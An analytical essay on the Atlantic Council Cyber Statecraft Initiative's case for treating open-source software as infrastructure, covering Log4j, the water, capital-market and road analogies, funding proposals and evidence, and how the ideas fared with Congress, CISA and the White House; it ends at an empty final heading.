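# The Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative on open-source software as infrastructure

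## Why call open-source software infrastructure, and who should look after it?

The Cyber Statecraft Initiative is a cybersecurity policy programme at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. It argues that governments and large companies should support open-source software much as they support water systems, financial markets and roads. *Avoiding the success trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023) sets out that view most fully.

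Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone inspect, modify and redistribute its source code, normally without warranty. It can be as small as left-pad, a package that adds characters to the left of a string of text, or as large as the Linux operating system. Synopsys, a software company, found open-source components in 97 percent of the codebases it surveyed for a 2022 report. Maintainers review changes to a project, fix its faults and publish its releases. Some are employees of companies such as Google and Microsoft, while others work unpaid in their spare time.

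A dependency is a component that another piece of software needs in order to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a company can rely on code that nobody there chose or has heard of. Programmers call the project that supplies code "upstream" and the products and users that rely on it "downstream".

The standard example is Log4j, a component that records events and errors in Java programs. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, manages it. On 10 December 2021, a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker take control of a computer remotely became public. The flaw had existed since 2013 and scored ten out of ten on the usual severity scale. Developers had integrated Log4j into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed the incident.

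Before firms could install a corrected version of Log4j, they had to find the old one, and most did not know where it was. Jeff Wayman and Brian Fox describe the search in *Driving Software Recalls*, an October 2023 paper from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Developers went through entire codebases, often scanning the disks of live servers, and large companies stopped work on new features. Firms had not kept lists of the components in their software. Scott and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of the uses of Log4j were indirect, meaning that it had arrived inside another component.

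One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on the board's review. The board also found less exploitation than experts had predicted, so the best-documented harm is the work of responding. With more money, the Log4j project might have caught the flaw sooner, but organisations would still have had to search their systems for it.

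### Where the idea came from

The comparison with infrastructure is older than Log4j. Eghbal (2016) argued in *Roads and Bridges*, a report supported by the Ford Foundation, that free public code is a necessary public good and that volunteers build and maintain most of it. The Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers* illustrates the point with RubyGems, a site that manages code that companies like Twitter and Airbnb relied on. In 2013 somebody noticed a serious security flaw there on a workday. All the maintainers had full-time jobs, so the repair waited until the weekend and the site stayed offline for days. In Eghbal's account, open source runs on people, and outsiders should act as its stewards and leave control with the communities that write it. She did not conclude that money alone would fix such problems.

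The initiative came to the subject from national security. In *Breaking Trust*, Herr, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected 115 publicly reported software supply chain attacks, or flaws that would have allowed one, from the previous ten years. States accounted for almost a quarter of them. Attacks through open-source packages were rarely the most damaging, but they often took trivial effort. As Herr and colleagues point out, the sample is not random, so it helps explain how such attacks work but is a poor guide to how common they are. *Breaking Trust* called open-source software "core infrastructure" and asked Congress for at least $25 million a year to secure it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would make the grants, and a team of six to eight people there would help run them, starting by mapping as many open-source dependencies as it could.

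In a 2020 report, Trey Herr and colleagues proposed letting victims sue the operators of large code repositories, such as GitHub, over attacks that came through code below a baseline of security practice, with damages capped at $100,000 per instance. Herr and Stewart Scott worked on both that report and its 2023 successor, but in 2023 they and their co-authors dropped the proposal. They asked repositories only to offer better security tools, and said platforms should not have to answer for the safety of everything they host.

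In 2021 the Plaintext Group, a technology policy group, proposed a similar plan. In *Securing Open Source Software at the Source*, Ramaswami asked Congress to create a Center for Open Source Software Infrastructure and Security, probably inside the Department of Homeland Security, to catalogue the most critical components and fund security work on them. Herr, the initiative's director, endorsed the plan in a personal capacity, as did his colleague Simon Handler and three people from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation.

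Schmidt Futures then helped fund the 2023 report, along with Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Omidyar Network and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body within the Linux Foundation. The same four support the Open Source Policy Network, a group of developers, maintainers and other stakeholders that the initiative convenes to draft policy. The network also collaborated on the report. Scott and colleagues state at the front of the report that, under the Atlantic Council's rules, donors do not determine its conclusions. OpenSSF is still in an odd position, because they also name it among the bodies that should write standards and coordinate what companies do.

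### From value to responsibility

The argument starts from a distinction the programmer Eric Raymond drew in 1997 between a program's sale value, which is what a buyer will pay for it, and its use value, which is what the user gains by running it. For most goods the two move together, so a firm whose product becomes indispensable can sell more of it or charge more, and can hire people to look after it. Open-source code costs nothing however much a user gains from it. A maintainer whose component becomes indispensable gets more users and presumably more fault reports, but no more income. This may be the "success trap" of the title, though Scott and colleagues never explain it.

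Scott and colleagues argue that a component becomes critical because of how it is used, which has little to do with who wrote it. The same logging code can run in a student's weekend project and in a bank's payment system. Its author did not choose the bank and may not know that the bank uses the code. Scott and colleagues conclude that responsibility rests first with the largest beneficiaries, by which they mean industry.

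The two steps before that conclusion are not enough to support it, because one can accept that banks made Log4j critical and still think its developers owe the world careful work. Scott and colleagues add that the licences offer no guarantees and that big users have the money and the engineers. They also point out, more or less in passing, that only the user knows what the code is for, so only the user can say how secure it has to be. This seems to me the strongest of their arguments.

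The report holds industry responsible but also addresses governments because firms can free-ride. A firm that pays to maintain Log4j also benefits its competitors, so each has reason to wait for another to go first. Scott and colleagues think no market mechanism solves this problem. They want public policy to push large users to do their share, and they want government, itself a very large user, to set the example.

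Scott and colleagues argue that significant similarity between open-source software and infrastructure "is sufficient" for guiding policy. They do not ask for it to be added to CISA's list of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. The similarities they point to are that the code does routine jobs out of sight, that other things depend on it on a large scale, that the public tends to notice it only when it fails, and that it has a mix of owners and caretakers. Their conclusion drops the qualification and says that open-source software "is infrastructure". Similarity supports a policy only where the two are actually alike, so each comparison needs checking separately. The comparison with roads and bridges leads to proposals about funding, while those with water and capital markets lead to proposals about use and risk.

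### Water: the duties of large users

Scott and colleagues want companies to handle open-source code the way people handle water from an unknown stream, which they don't assume is safe to drink. Whoever draws the water tests and treats it for its intended use, and water for a hydroelectric dam need not be drinkable. They also note that a few large technology vendors use far more open-source code than everyone else, just as a few users, such as large farms and power stations, draw far more water.

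Scott and colleagues take their legal models from Nevada, the driest US state, which passed two relevant bills in 2017. SB 47 made it state policy to manage all of Nevada's waters together, whatever their source. They infer that policy should govern where and how people use software at least as much as how developers write it. This is a loose reading, since managing all waters together is different from ranking users by their demands. SB 74 is a closer fit. It requires water suppliers to draw up conservation plans, with extra requirements for larger suppliers. These suppliers bring water from the river to the tap, much as software vendors bring open-source projects to customers. The software equivalent is a "Sustainable OSS Usage Plan", in which a large user would set out how it manages its own risk and supports the projects it depends on.

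The obvious objection is that code does not run out. One company's copy of Log4j leaves every other copy intact, and Scott and colleagues concede that a quota on use would make little sense. They keep only the general principle that the biggest users carry the biggest obligations. They could have added that heavy use does consume maintainers' time. One respondent to their survey described a widely used project with critical flaws. When asked when the fixes would come, its only maintainer answered that "it simply depends on my spare time".

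Two proposals follow from the duties of large users:

- The federal government would set up one or more open source program offices, units that manage an organisation's use of open-source software and its contributions back. A single office could sit in the Office of Management and Budget or the General Services Administration, or each agency could have a small one under a Chief Open Source Officer. Agencies would also pay for staff to attend the conferences where open-source communities meet.
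- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the technical standards that US agencies follow, would publish a framework for responsible use. It would cover risk assessment, and it would treat contributing back upstream as a basic sign of a mature organisation. Government buyers could take a commercial vendor's compliance into account without making it a hard condition, so that non-profits and individuals who cannot afford a compliance programme would stay eligible.

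A third proposal draws on US policy for abandoned mines. The United States has more than half a million of them, and many leak into rivers. The Environmental Protection Agency's Good Samaritan policy shields volunteers from liability when they clean up these mines. Open-source software has abandoned projects too. Tidelift, a company that works with maintainers, estimated in 2019 that 10 to 20 percent of commonly used packages had no active maintainer. Scott and colleagues suggest that experienced companies and non-profits write a best-practice standard for contributing to open-source projects, so that smaller firms feel safe letting their staff help.

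The proposal offers less than the comparison with the mine policy suggests. The mine policy works by limiting liability, whereas Scott and colleagues say plainly that their standard "is not a form of liability protection". It would show a cautious legal department what careful volunteering looks like. Elsewhere they sensibly ask governments to preserve the protection that developers already have, but this would barely change the legal position of outside volunteers.

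### Capital markets: finding the weak points

Scott and colleagues think software has a problem similar to that of the mortgage securities banks and investors held before the 2008 financial crisis. Those securities were built from thousands of mortgages. Rating agencies misjudged the risk of the mortgages, and few holders could check it for themselves. A finished software product is also a bundle of components, and the firm that assembled it knows far more about them than the customer does. One bad component can be in thousands of products at once, which creates systemic risk, the risk that a single failure harms many systems together.

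Congress responded to the crisis by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council looks for firms and utilities whose failure would spread, and it can subject them to extra regulation. The software counterpart would be an Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management. It is a little unclear where the office would sit, because the report's summary places it within CISA, while the body describes a central government office that draws on expertise from agencies such as the National Security Agency and CISA.

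The office would start by mapping the dependencies of one or more federal computer systems. Among other sources, it would use software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software and which the government could collect from vendors when it buys from them. It would then map other systems, followed by critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, to find the most widely used components. A project that is both widely used and struggling would be a candidate for targeted support.

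The office would later run stress tests, like those regulators use to check whether a bank could survive a shock with the cash it has. Using real dependency data, it would suppose that a particular package had failed or that an attacker had taken it over, and trace which systems would fail as a result. Operators in critical sectors might have to keep contingency plans for such an event, and could rehearse for a flaw deep in their software or an attack on the tools developers use.

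Maintainers would face no new rules. Scott and colleagues call extra burdens on them a "non-starter" because maintainers are already short of time and money and because, by the report's own logic, users made the component critical. Avoiding new rules also has a bureaucratic advantage, because responsibility for cybersecurity in Washington is spread over many agencies, and an office that only gathers information is less likely to fight with them over jurisdiction.

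This restraint means that the proposed office, unlike the financial council, could not back its findings with regulation. Scott and colleagues expect "obdurate industry resistance" to handing over component lists and suggest that Congress may have to help. The government can use its purchasing power to press its own suppliers, but a company that sells nothing to the government could decline, and its dependencies would remain unmapped.

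A map of weak points would also help attackers. Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and say government would need to safeguard the data, as it does with sensitive financial data, but they do not explain how. A list of popular packages poses less of a risk, since the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers already published one that included Log4j in March 2022, three months after the Log4j vulnerability became public. But the pilot projects would record which federal systems run which components, and that would be much more useful to an intruder.

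### The case for making vendors answer

Wayman and Fox extend the same principle to companies that sell software. Their DFRLab paper uses the car recall as its model. In 2020 Toyota learned that a faulty machine at an engine plant might have let through engines that leaked coolant. It traced the engines by serial number, recalled about 44,000 of the millions of vehicles it had sold, and found the defect in roughly 250. Most software firms had no equivalent of those serial numbers for Log4j, so they were like a carmaker that has to recall every car it ever sold to find the ones with the bad part.

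Wayman and Fox therefore want a national standard of care. Vendors would have to identify and evaluate the open-source components in their products, catalogue them, set a policy for choosing them, monitor them continuously for new flaws, and tell customers quickly when one appears. Their best evidence is that in 96 percent of downloads of components with known flaws, the maintainers had already released a safe version.

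Both men work for Sonatype, which sells tools for tracking open-source components and would benefit from a legal duty to track them. The 96 percent figure is Sonatype's own. They are also careless with some numbers, giving the share of Log4j downloads that were still vulnerable as 23 percent in one passage and a third in another. But their central claim has outside support. The government's review board found that the organisations that responded best to Log4j understood where they used it, and that few could respond so well, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*.

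The Cyber Statecraft Initiative advises each vendor to pick the best component for a job and use it exclusively, such as a single logging framework, like Log4j, across all products. This makes a flaw easier for one company to trace, but it is in tension with the worry about systemic risk. If every company follows the advice and they all choose the same component, the whole economy depends more heavily on a few projects.

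The initiative also surveyed people in the field about who should do more. The anonymous survey ran from November 2022 to January 2023, through channels including OpenSSF's Slack workspace and a European mailing list. It could have reached more than 2,000 people, and 46 answered. Of those, 65 percent agreed that open source needs a government role for its long-term health. Asked to pick one party that should take more responsibility for security, 43.5 percent chose industry as a whole, 19.6 percent chose technology vendors, 17.4 percent chose government, and 4.3 percent (two people) chose open-source developers.

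About 2 percent responded, so these figures cannot represent open-source developers in general, and Scott and colleagues admit that the small sample limits what they can learn. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were maintainers, who had an obvious reason to say that somebody else should do more. But technology vendors were the largest group of employers in the sample, with 16 of the 46, so at least some of the people asking industry to do more were probably talking about their own companies.

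## How should maintenance be paid for, and does money make the software safer?

The comparison with roads and bridges is about funding. People notice a bridge when it collapses, but they easily put off the years of dull repairs that would have kept it standing. Scott and colleagues see the same pattern in software, where money tends to arrive after a disaster like Log4j, with no promise that it will continue. Code does not wear out like asphalt, but most components still need somebody to keep updating them because programming languages change and attackers learn new methods.

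The Cyber Statecraft Initiative's model for steady funding is the US Highway Trust Fund, which draws mainly on fuel taxes and pays for building and maintaining roads, largely through grants to state and local governments. The fund has been less steady than the comparison suggests, since Congress has had to step in when it ran short.

Scott and colleagues admit that a fuel tax would not suit open-source software. The tax also serves to discourage driving, which does harm, whereas using open-source software harms nobody and they do not want less of it. They suggest tax credits for companies that contribute code upstream or donate to a fund.

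A fuel tax also charges drivers roughly by how much they drive. Software has no equivalent charge, because nobody counts the copies. Scott and colleagues would use money from corporate tax, which is based on profit. A profitable firm that runs little open-source code would pay more than a loss-making firm that depends on it entirely, which fits poorly with their principle that the biggest users owe the most.

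### Three ways to pay

The 2023 report makes three funding proposals.

| Proposal | Size | Who pays | Who receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-of-opportunity fund | Single or tens of millions of dollars | The federal government, through CISA | Critical projects with an urgent need | Fixes before or during a crisis, and the cost of meeting security requirements |
| OSS Trust | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Congress, through regular appropriations and a small share of corporate tax, plus donors | Existing projects and their maintainers, mostly through software foundations and other non-profits | Long-term maintenance, training and security reviews |
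| Adopt-a-package | No figure | Companies and other donors, perhaps with government help | Important packages without a maintainer | Continuing maintenance, security fixes and rewrites |

The OSS Trust is the most ambitious proposal, though Scott and colleagues do not say whether "hundreds of millions" means each year or in total. The Trust would start small, review the security of hundreds of projects at a time, and help rewrite old code in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of bugs. Scott and colleagues want it to support existing projects because public funds often prefer new ones. For example, *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Germany's Software Sprint programme gave €12.3 million to 293 projects. About two-thirds finished a working prototype, but more than half struggled to find further money.

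Adopt-a-package is the vaguest proposal. An abandoned package has no maintainer to receive the money, so the donor would also have to find a programmer. Scott and colleagues point to thanks.dev, a start-up that helps companies fund the packages they use and the packages those depend on. Funding dependencies matters because few companies would have thought of sponsoring Log4j by name.

In the initiative's small survey, mostly of maintainers, about 70 percent agreed that government support must include direct financial investment. When respondents ranked five kinds of help for maintainers, 25 of the 46 put direct funding first and 14 put security testing first. For downstream users' security, 22 put direct funding first and 18 put security testing first.

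### Germany's fund and an American proposal

Germany already has a public fund for this work, the Sovereign Tech Fund, which is now one of the Sovereign Tech Agency's programmes. Scott and colleagues hoped it might one day join an international scheme. It had €17 million to spend in 2024, according to *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025), which is in the range of the target-of-opportunity fund and far below the OSS Trust. It pays mainly for developing and maintaining established code that other software builds on, and does not fund prototypes or the applications people use directly.

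The fund's effect on security is hard to establish. Osborne and colleagues, one of whom worked at the agency, wrote in 2024 that the effects of public funding on open source "remain poorly understood" and had no agreed measure. German support may also be less dependable than it looks from Washington. Menhard's *Kein Moos für Open Source* reported in November 2026 that the government was neglecting its coalition promises on open source, and that experts saw this especially in the draft budget for 2027.

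The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, wants a US counterpart to the German fund. Its *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* proposes a fund that government, companies, universities and philanthropists would pay into and an independent non-profit would run. It cites the German fund's support for Log4j's maintainers as an example to follow. The White House would first have officials compare American needs with the German model and draft a law, and Congress would then appropriate the money. FAS does not specify the fund's size or how to divide the cost, so companies could still wait for one another to pay.

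### Who chooses, and who gains control?

A government that pays for some projects and not others can be accused of picking winners. Scott and colleagues reply that open source already has winners, the projects that everybody uses, and that government can rely on foundations that know them. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism. But while a project's popularity shows that its failure would hurt many people, it is little evidence of whether a grant would help.

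At the German fund, staff technologists and outside experts make that judgement by assessing applicants' answers to 12 main questions about their projects. The process can take six months. The agency also looks for projects itself, which helps maintainers who are too busy to apply.

A formula would be quicker, but people can manipulate it. Swierzy and colleagues examined tea, which plans to reward projects in cryptocurrency using a formula based on PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. They found a related attack on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, that used false identities. They judged the German fund highly resistant to fraud.

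Corporate control is a bigger worry for adopt-a-package, because companies would choose the projects. They could swamp a small project with their own contributions, or keep the best features for a paid version. Scott and colleagues answer that such schemes should put practical support ahead of publicity, but a company can give practical support and still steer a project towards its own needs.

The evidence on company involvement is mixed. Swierzy and colleagues reviewed 21 papers and found that projects dominated by companies were less likely to survive, although management by a commercial firm could also help a project succeed. Several core developers of the programming language Rust left because of Amazon's involvement. By contrast, Osborne and colleagues describe how companies sponsored the machine-learning library scikit-learn through a consortium, which helped to balance their influence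 and paid for full-time maintainers. This is only one project, but it supports paying through an intermediary, as the OSS Trust would.

### The 2024 funding study

All these proposals assume that money makes software safer, an assumption the initiative tested in April 2024. *O$$ Security*, by Meyers and Brackett (2024) with Stewart Scott, compared funded and unfunded projects among the 1,000 most popular packages in npm and the 1,000 most popular in PyPI, the main registry for Python. One line of the method gives the number as 100, which must be a mistake, because the study counts 243 Python projects with sponsored contributors.

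A program called funder-finder looked for signs of six kinds of funding. These included sponsorship through the code-hosting site GitHub, for the organisation behind a project or any of its top three contributors. They also included money from Tidelift, which pays maintainers out of companies' subscriptions, and from Open Collective, a fundraising site. Funder-finder records whether a source exists, but the study has no figures for how much each one paid, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of an extra $10,000.

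The study measured security with Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that runs 18 automatic checks on a project. These include whether somebody reviews new code before the project accepts it, whether the project has been active recently, and whether it has a written security policy. Each check is scored from 0 to 10, and the overall score is an average weighted toward the more serious risks.

| Funding | Python score | Difference from unfunded | npm score | Difference from unfunded |
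|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | | 4.30 | |
| Any | 5.58 | +0.41 | 4.26 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| GitHub, organisation | 6.01 | +0.84 | 5.68 | +1.38 |
| GitHub, individual | 5.52 | +0.35 | 4.31 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | +1.38 | 4.34 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | +1.19 | 5.42 | +1.12 |

If all 18 checks counted equally, raising one from zero to full marks would add 0.56 to a project's score. The average funded Python project's lead is therefore equivalent to less than one check, and the lead of a project with Tidelift money is equivalent to about two and a half. In npm, funding as a whole makes no difference to scores, although projects with organisational sponsorship or Open Collective money do score higher. Only 53 of the 1,000 npm projects had organisational sponsorship.

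Meyers and Brackett also found that projects with several funders tended to score higher. Python projects with one funder averaged 5.25, barely above the unfunded ones, while those with two averaged 6.41. So nearly all of the funded Python projects' advantage comes from the 81 with two or more funders. A second funder may pay for work the first could not, or well-run projects may be good at attracting funders.

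The study's npm figures are inconsistent. It lists 585 projects with one funding source, 108 with two, 164 with three and 11 with four, which makes 1,337 instances of funding, but its count by type of funding comes to only 877. The totals would match if about 11 projects, instead of 164, had three sources. If 164 is a misprint, the claim that npm projects with three or more funders score higher is based on only about 22 projects.

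The paper also has smaller problems. The text says that sponsorship of individuals does not appear to affect security, but the Python table marks the 0.35-point difference associated with it as statistically significant. The average for unfunded npm projects is 4.30 in one table and 4.21 in another, though funding as a whole does not look useful for npm projects with either figure.

The two registries are also hard to compare because the study ranked Python packages by downloads and npm packages by how many other packages depend on them. The difference in results may have as much to do with how the packages were chosen as with funding.

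### What else could explain the scores?

Good projects may simply attract money, as Meyers and Brackett say, and their detailed results make this quite plausible. On the check for recent activity, projects with Open Collective money scored about four points higher than unfunded ones in both registries. Money could have kept those projects active, but donors are also unlikely to give to a project that looks abandoned.

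Some funders also require practices that raise a project's Scorecard score. Tidelift's terms require a security policy, and Scorecard's check for one can be satisfied by a file with the right name. In npm, Tidelift projects scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded projects on that check but 3.74 points lower on the use of tools that keep dependencies up to date. Their overall scores were nearly the same. Tidelift projects did better on fixing known vulnerabilities, so the money may have improved security as well as paperwork.

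Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve on particular Scorecard checks and tracked them for 20 months, which gives better evidence of cause than a single snapshot. The projects' scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. More than half of the group were either neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to continue it. As Meyers and Brackett note, the sample is small and Tidelift describes the comparison group only vaguely. The result suggests that maintainers will do specific security work if paid for it, a more plausible claim than that any donation makes a project safer.

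PyPI, the Python package registry, had supported two-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder to hijack, since 2019, but few maintainers had adopted it. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, then paid for an engineer, Mike Fiedler, who made two-factor authentication mandatory in stages and persuaded people to comply. Zhou says in *Open Source Security* that every package on PyPI now comes from an account that uses it. She manages open-source funding at Amazon Web Services, so she has an interest in believing such funding works, but the change is easy to check and protects users whatever a project's Scorecard result.

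Maintainers' paid time has become scarcer relative to their work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in 2026 that vulnerability reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of two years earlier. AI has made many of them accurate, but a person still has to check each report and fix the flaw it describes. He announced that during July 2026 curl would accept reports only from customers with a support contract. Such a contract is closer to a road toll than any of the initiative's three proposals, because the users who most need the maintainer's time pay for it.

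### Does a better score mean safer software?

A project can follow good practices and still ship dangerous bugs. Meyers and Brackett left it to others to test Scorecard against security outcomes. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, did so for 146,951 npm packages. They counted known open vulnerabilities and measured how long packages kept using outdated dependencies after a newer version came out. Packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated faster. This held when they matched high-scoring packages with low-scoring ones of similar age, size and popularity.

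The link with vulnerabilities may be partly circular, because one of Scorecard's 18 checks lowers a project's score for having open vulnerabilities. An earlier study that Zahan worked on found the opposite, that packages following more of the practices had more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute that result to the study's smaller sample and incomplete data.

Their results were less encouraging for urgent repairs. They measured how long a package kept using a vulnerable dependency after a safe version was available, which they could do for only about 22,000 packages. A simple regression linked higher scores with faster repairs, but in the matched comparison high-scoring packages took about 75 days longer. High scores were linked with faster repairs in large, new projects with many contributors, but with slower repairs in small, old projects with few. Advocates of public funding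 usually have the small, old projects in mind, and Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may add to those projects' workload. A grant that required the practices without paying for the extra hours could increase that workload.

### Does the money reach the packages that matter?

Even well-designed funding does little good if it goes to the wrong packages. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, modelled how changes in the maintenance of 718,750 PyPI packages could affect the packages that rely on them. For each package, they supposed that its score on Scorecard's check for recent activity rose to 10 or fell to 0, then multiplied the change in score by the number of packages that rely on that package, directly or indirectly. About 0.1 percent of the packages, 730 in all, accounted for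 some 80 percent of the possible effect. The OSS Trust, which would review hundreds of projects at a time, could plausibly cover that many.

Existing schemes reach only part of this group. The 20,433 Python projects whose owners had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors accounted for 28 percent of the possible improvement. The 97 packages supported by a fund run with the data service ecosyste.ms accounted for 26 percent, and Tidelift's 277 accounted for 23 percent. The model compares which packages each scheme chose and assumes the same change in every case, so it does not show that any of the schemes improved maintenance.

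Nesbitt, who runs ecosyste.ms and was pleased with its result, points out that the measure gives zero to several packages near the top of the ranking for improvement because they are finished and seldom need changes. Paying somebody to change them would raise their scores without making anyone safer. The same check feeds into the overall Scorecard result, so it can also mark down finished projects in the 2024 study.

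The model's other scenario, in which maintenance stops, avoids this problem because a package already at zero cannot fall further. In that scenario, each of the three schemes covered 37 to 39 percent of the possible damage. Nesbitt's separate list of 523 critical Python packages covered about 76 percent, so it seems feasible to find most of the packages whose neglect would do the most harm.

Getting money to maintainers is harder. Of the 730 packages in the model, 97 percent gave contact details but only 34 percent linked to a donation page. A fund that relied on donation pages would miss most of the packages, so it would have to write to the maintainers. In a project without a formal organisation, it may not be obvious who should receive the money.

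## What came of the work with OpenSSF, CISA and the White House?

OpenSSF helped pay for the initiative and circulate its survey, and people close to OpenSSF read drafts of the 2023 report. Scott and colleagues thank Brian Fox of Sonatype and David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation, among others, for their feedback. By November 2023, Fox sat on OpenSSF's governing board and chaired the committee behind its advice to the White House on open-source security, and Wheeler was the committee's facilitator (OpenSSF 2023).

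OpenSSF also publicised the report by running a guest post on its blog in March 2023. The post, *Why Open Source is Infrastructure, and Why it Matters* by Ramaswami and Scott (2023), summarised the three comparisons and most of the proposals. Ramaswami had written the Plaintext Group's 2021 plan, and Scott was the report's first author. They said the idea of open source as infrastructure was "at the heart of OpenSSF's mission" and described OpenSSF's security plan as part of the same effort. They did not mention that OpenSSF had helped fund the report.

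The relationship with OpenSSF was useful because its channels included many maintainers, who are hard to reach from Washington. But it also meant an industry-backed body was involved in the report from funding to publicity.

Some of the report's conclusions can't have pleased OpenSSF's corporate members much, particularly that industry should carry most of the responsibility and hand over lists of its components. Others suited them, since most of the duties on companies are voluntary and the report drops Herr's 2020 idea of lawsuits against code repositories such as GitHub, a founding member of OpenSSF. There is no evidence that OpenSSF asked for the change, and the argument that users make a component critical could explain it. Still, the Atlantic Council's rule that donors do not determine conclusions does little to control whose views the authors heard.

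### Congress

The initiative had its most direct access to government in February 2022, a year before the report, when the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on Log4j. In *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, Herr (2022) asked the committee for a small open-source office inside CISA, much like the team he and his colleagues had proposed in 2020. He also wanted CISA to assess risk across the whole technology industry, looking at both widely used products and the components inside them.

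Herr also asked for $20 million to $30 million a year for a centre that would pay for security tools, audits and rewrites. Maintainers could apply for grants of under $500,000. He expected federal support to rise above $100 million a year within three to five years. He warned that CISA awarded grants much more slowly than industry did, and suggested that Congress ask the agency how to speed them up. The 2023 report assigns the emergency fund to CISA, even though speed matters most for that fund.

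Seven months after the hearing, the committee's leaders, Gary Peters and Rob Portman, introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act (S.4913). In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Help Secure Open Source Software*, Herr welcomed it as the first bill to "codify open source software as public infrastructure". That description was generous, because the U.S. Senate's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023*, a later version of the bill, calls open source "part of the foundation of digital infrastructure" only in a list of findings, which create no duties.

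The bill would have required CISA to publish a framework within a year for judging the risk of open-source components. CISA would then have had to assess and rank the components that federal agencies use, at least every two years. If a study found it feasible, CISA could have tried the same assessment with critical infrastructure operators who volunteered. One to five agencies would have set up pilot open-source offices for up to four years. The bill gave no agency new regulatory power.

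Much of this resembles the 2023 report's federal open source program offices and its Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management. But the 2022 bill came before the report, and Scott and colleagues cite it as something to build on. If the initiative influenced the bill, it did so through Herr's testimony. He asked for open-source staff at CISA and a risk assessment that used component lists, and the text includes similar provisions. Others wanted similar things, including the Plaintext Group a year earlier, so the senators may not have taken these ideas from him. The 2023 text has no equivalent of the grants for maintainers.

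The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 4913, Securing Open Source Software Act of 2022* (2022) put the bill's cost at $275 million over five years. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 19 December 2022, two weeks before that Congress ended, and went no further, according to LegiScan's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2022* (2022). Peters reintroduced it in 2023 with Josh Hawley, and a companion bill appeared in the House. The Senate version reached the calendar in May 2023, as LegiScan shows, but it did not become law either. Nobody seems to have reintroduced it since.

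### The White House and CISA

The White House published its National Cybersecurity Strategy in March 2023, three weeks after the initiative's report. The strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure software they sell, but exempting open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. This agrees with the initiative's view that responsibility lies downstream, but the report is unlikely to be the source, because Scott and colleagues already knew that the White House was discussing such an exemption. They called the exemption warranted but "underwhelming", because they had heard of no new support for open source to go with it.

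In 2022 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, convened an interagency working group called the Open-Source Software Security Initiative. In August 2023 ONCD, CISA and three other agencies asked the public what the government should prioritise in open-source security. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2023) later extended the deadline for responses to 8 November.

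The agencies received 107 public replies, including one from the Atlantic Council. The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024) cites only that reply for the idea that NIST should develop a framework for responsible open-source consumption. This is the best-documented case of one of the seven proposals reaching the White House. The proposal seems to have made little further progress there, since the summary's list of twelve completed or planned agency activities does not include the framework.

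OpenSSF's reply also had much in common with the 2023 report. OpenSSF asked for guidance on tax credits for companies that contribute to open source, and wanted the government to favour contractors who give back to the projects they use. OpenSSF funded the initiative, and two reviewers of the initiative's report had led the work on OpenSSF's reply, but the White House could easily have taken the two replies for independent support.

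CISA published its Open Source Software Security Roadmap in September 2023. The roadmap's plan to identify the components that federal agencies and critical infrastructure depend on, and to rank them by risk, is close to the first job of the proposed systemic risk office. CISA and another part of the Department of Homeland Security then began a project to measure how widely critical infrastructure uses particular components. CISA later described its role as showing up "as a community member", which is very different from an office modelled on a financial stability council. Jack Cable, who had commented on drafts of the 2023 report, was working at CISA by May 2023. He could have carried ideas from the report to CISA, but there is no record that he did.

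In January 2024 the interagency working group published a report on its first full year of work. According to IBM's *ONCD releases request for information*, the group's aims included a strategic approach to the government's own use of open source and sustained long-term investment in open-source security. The Atlantic Council's 2023 report had called for both, but these aims are so broad that almost anyone in the field could have proposed them.

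The August 2024 summary lists more specific achievements. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, had opened the first open source program office at a federal agency. CISA and an OpenSSF working group had written voluntary security principles for package repositories, including multi-factor authentication. The government had also paid for a tool that converts software bills of materials between formats, and had handed it over to OpenSSF. On this evidence, CISA worked more closely with OpenSSF than with the initiative. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law complained that the summary combined the public's replies with a "laundry list" of government projects and avoided concrete recommendations.

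CISA also asked its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee how to encourage "safe consumption norms" for open-source software while getting companies and federal agencies to contribute fixes back. In its 2024 paper, the committee raised a problem that the 2023 report largely passes over. Nginx, which runs about a third of the web servers observed online, comes in a free version and a paid one. If a vendor puts security improvements only in the paid version, users who want to save money have a reason to run less secure software.

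### What changed from 2025

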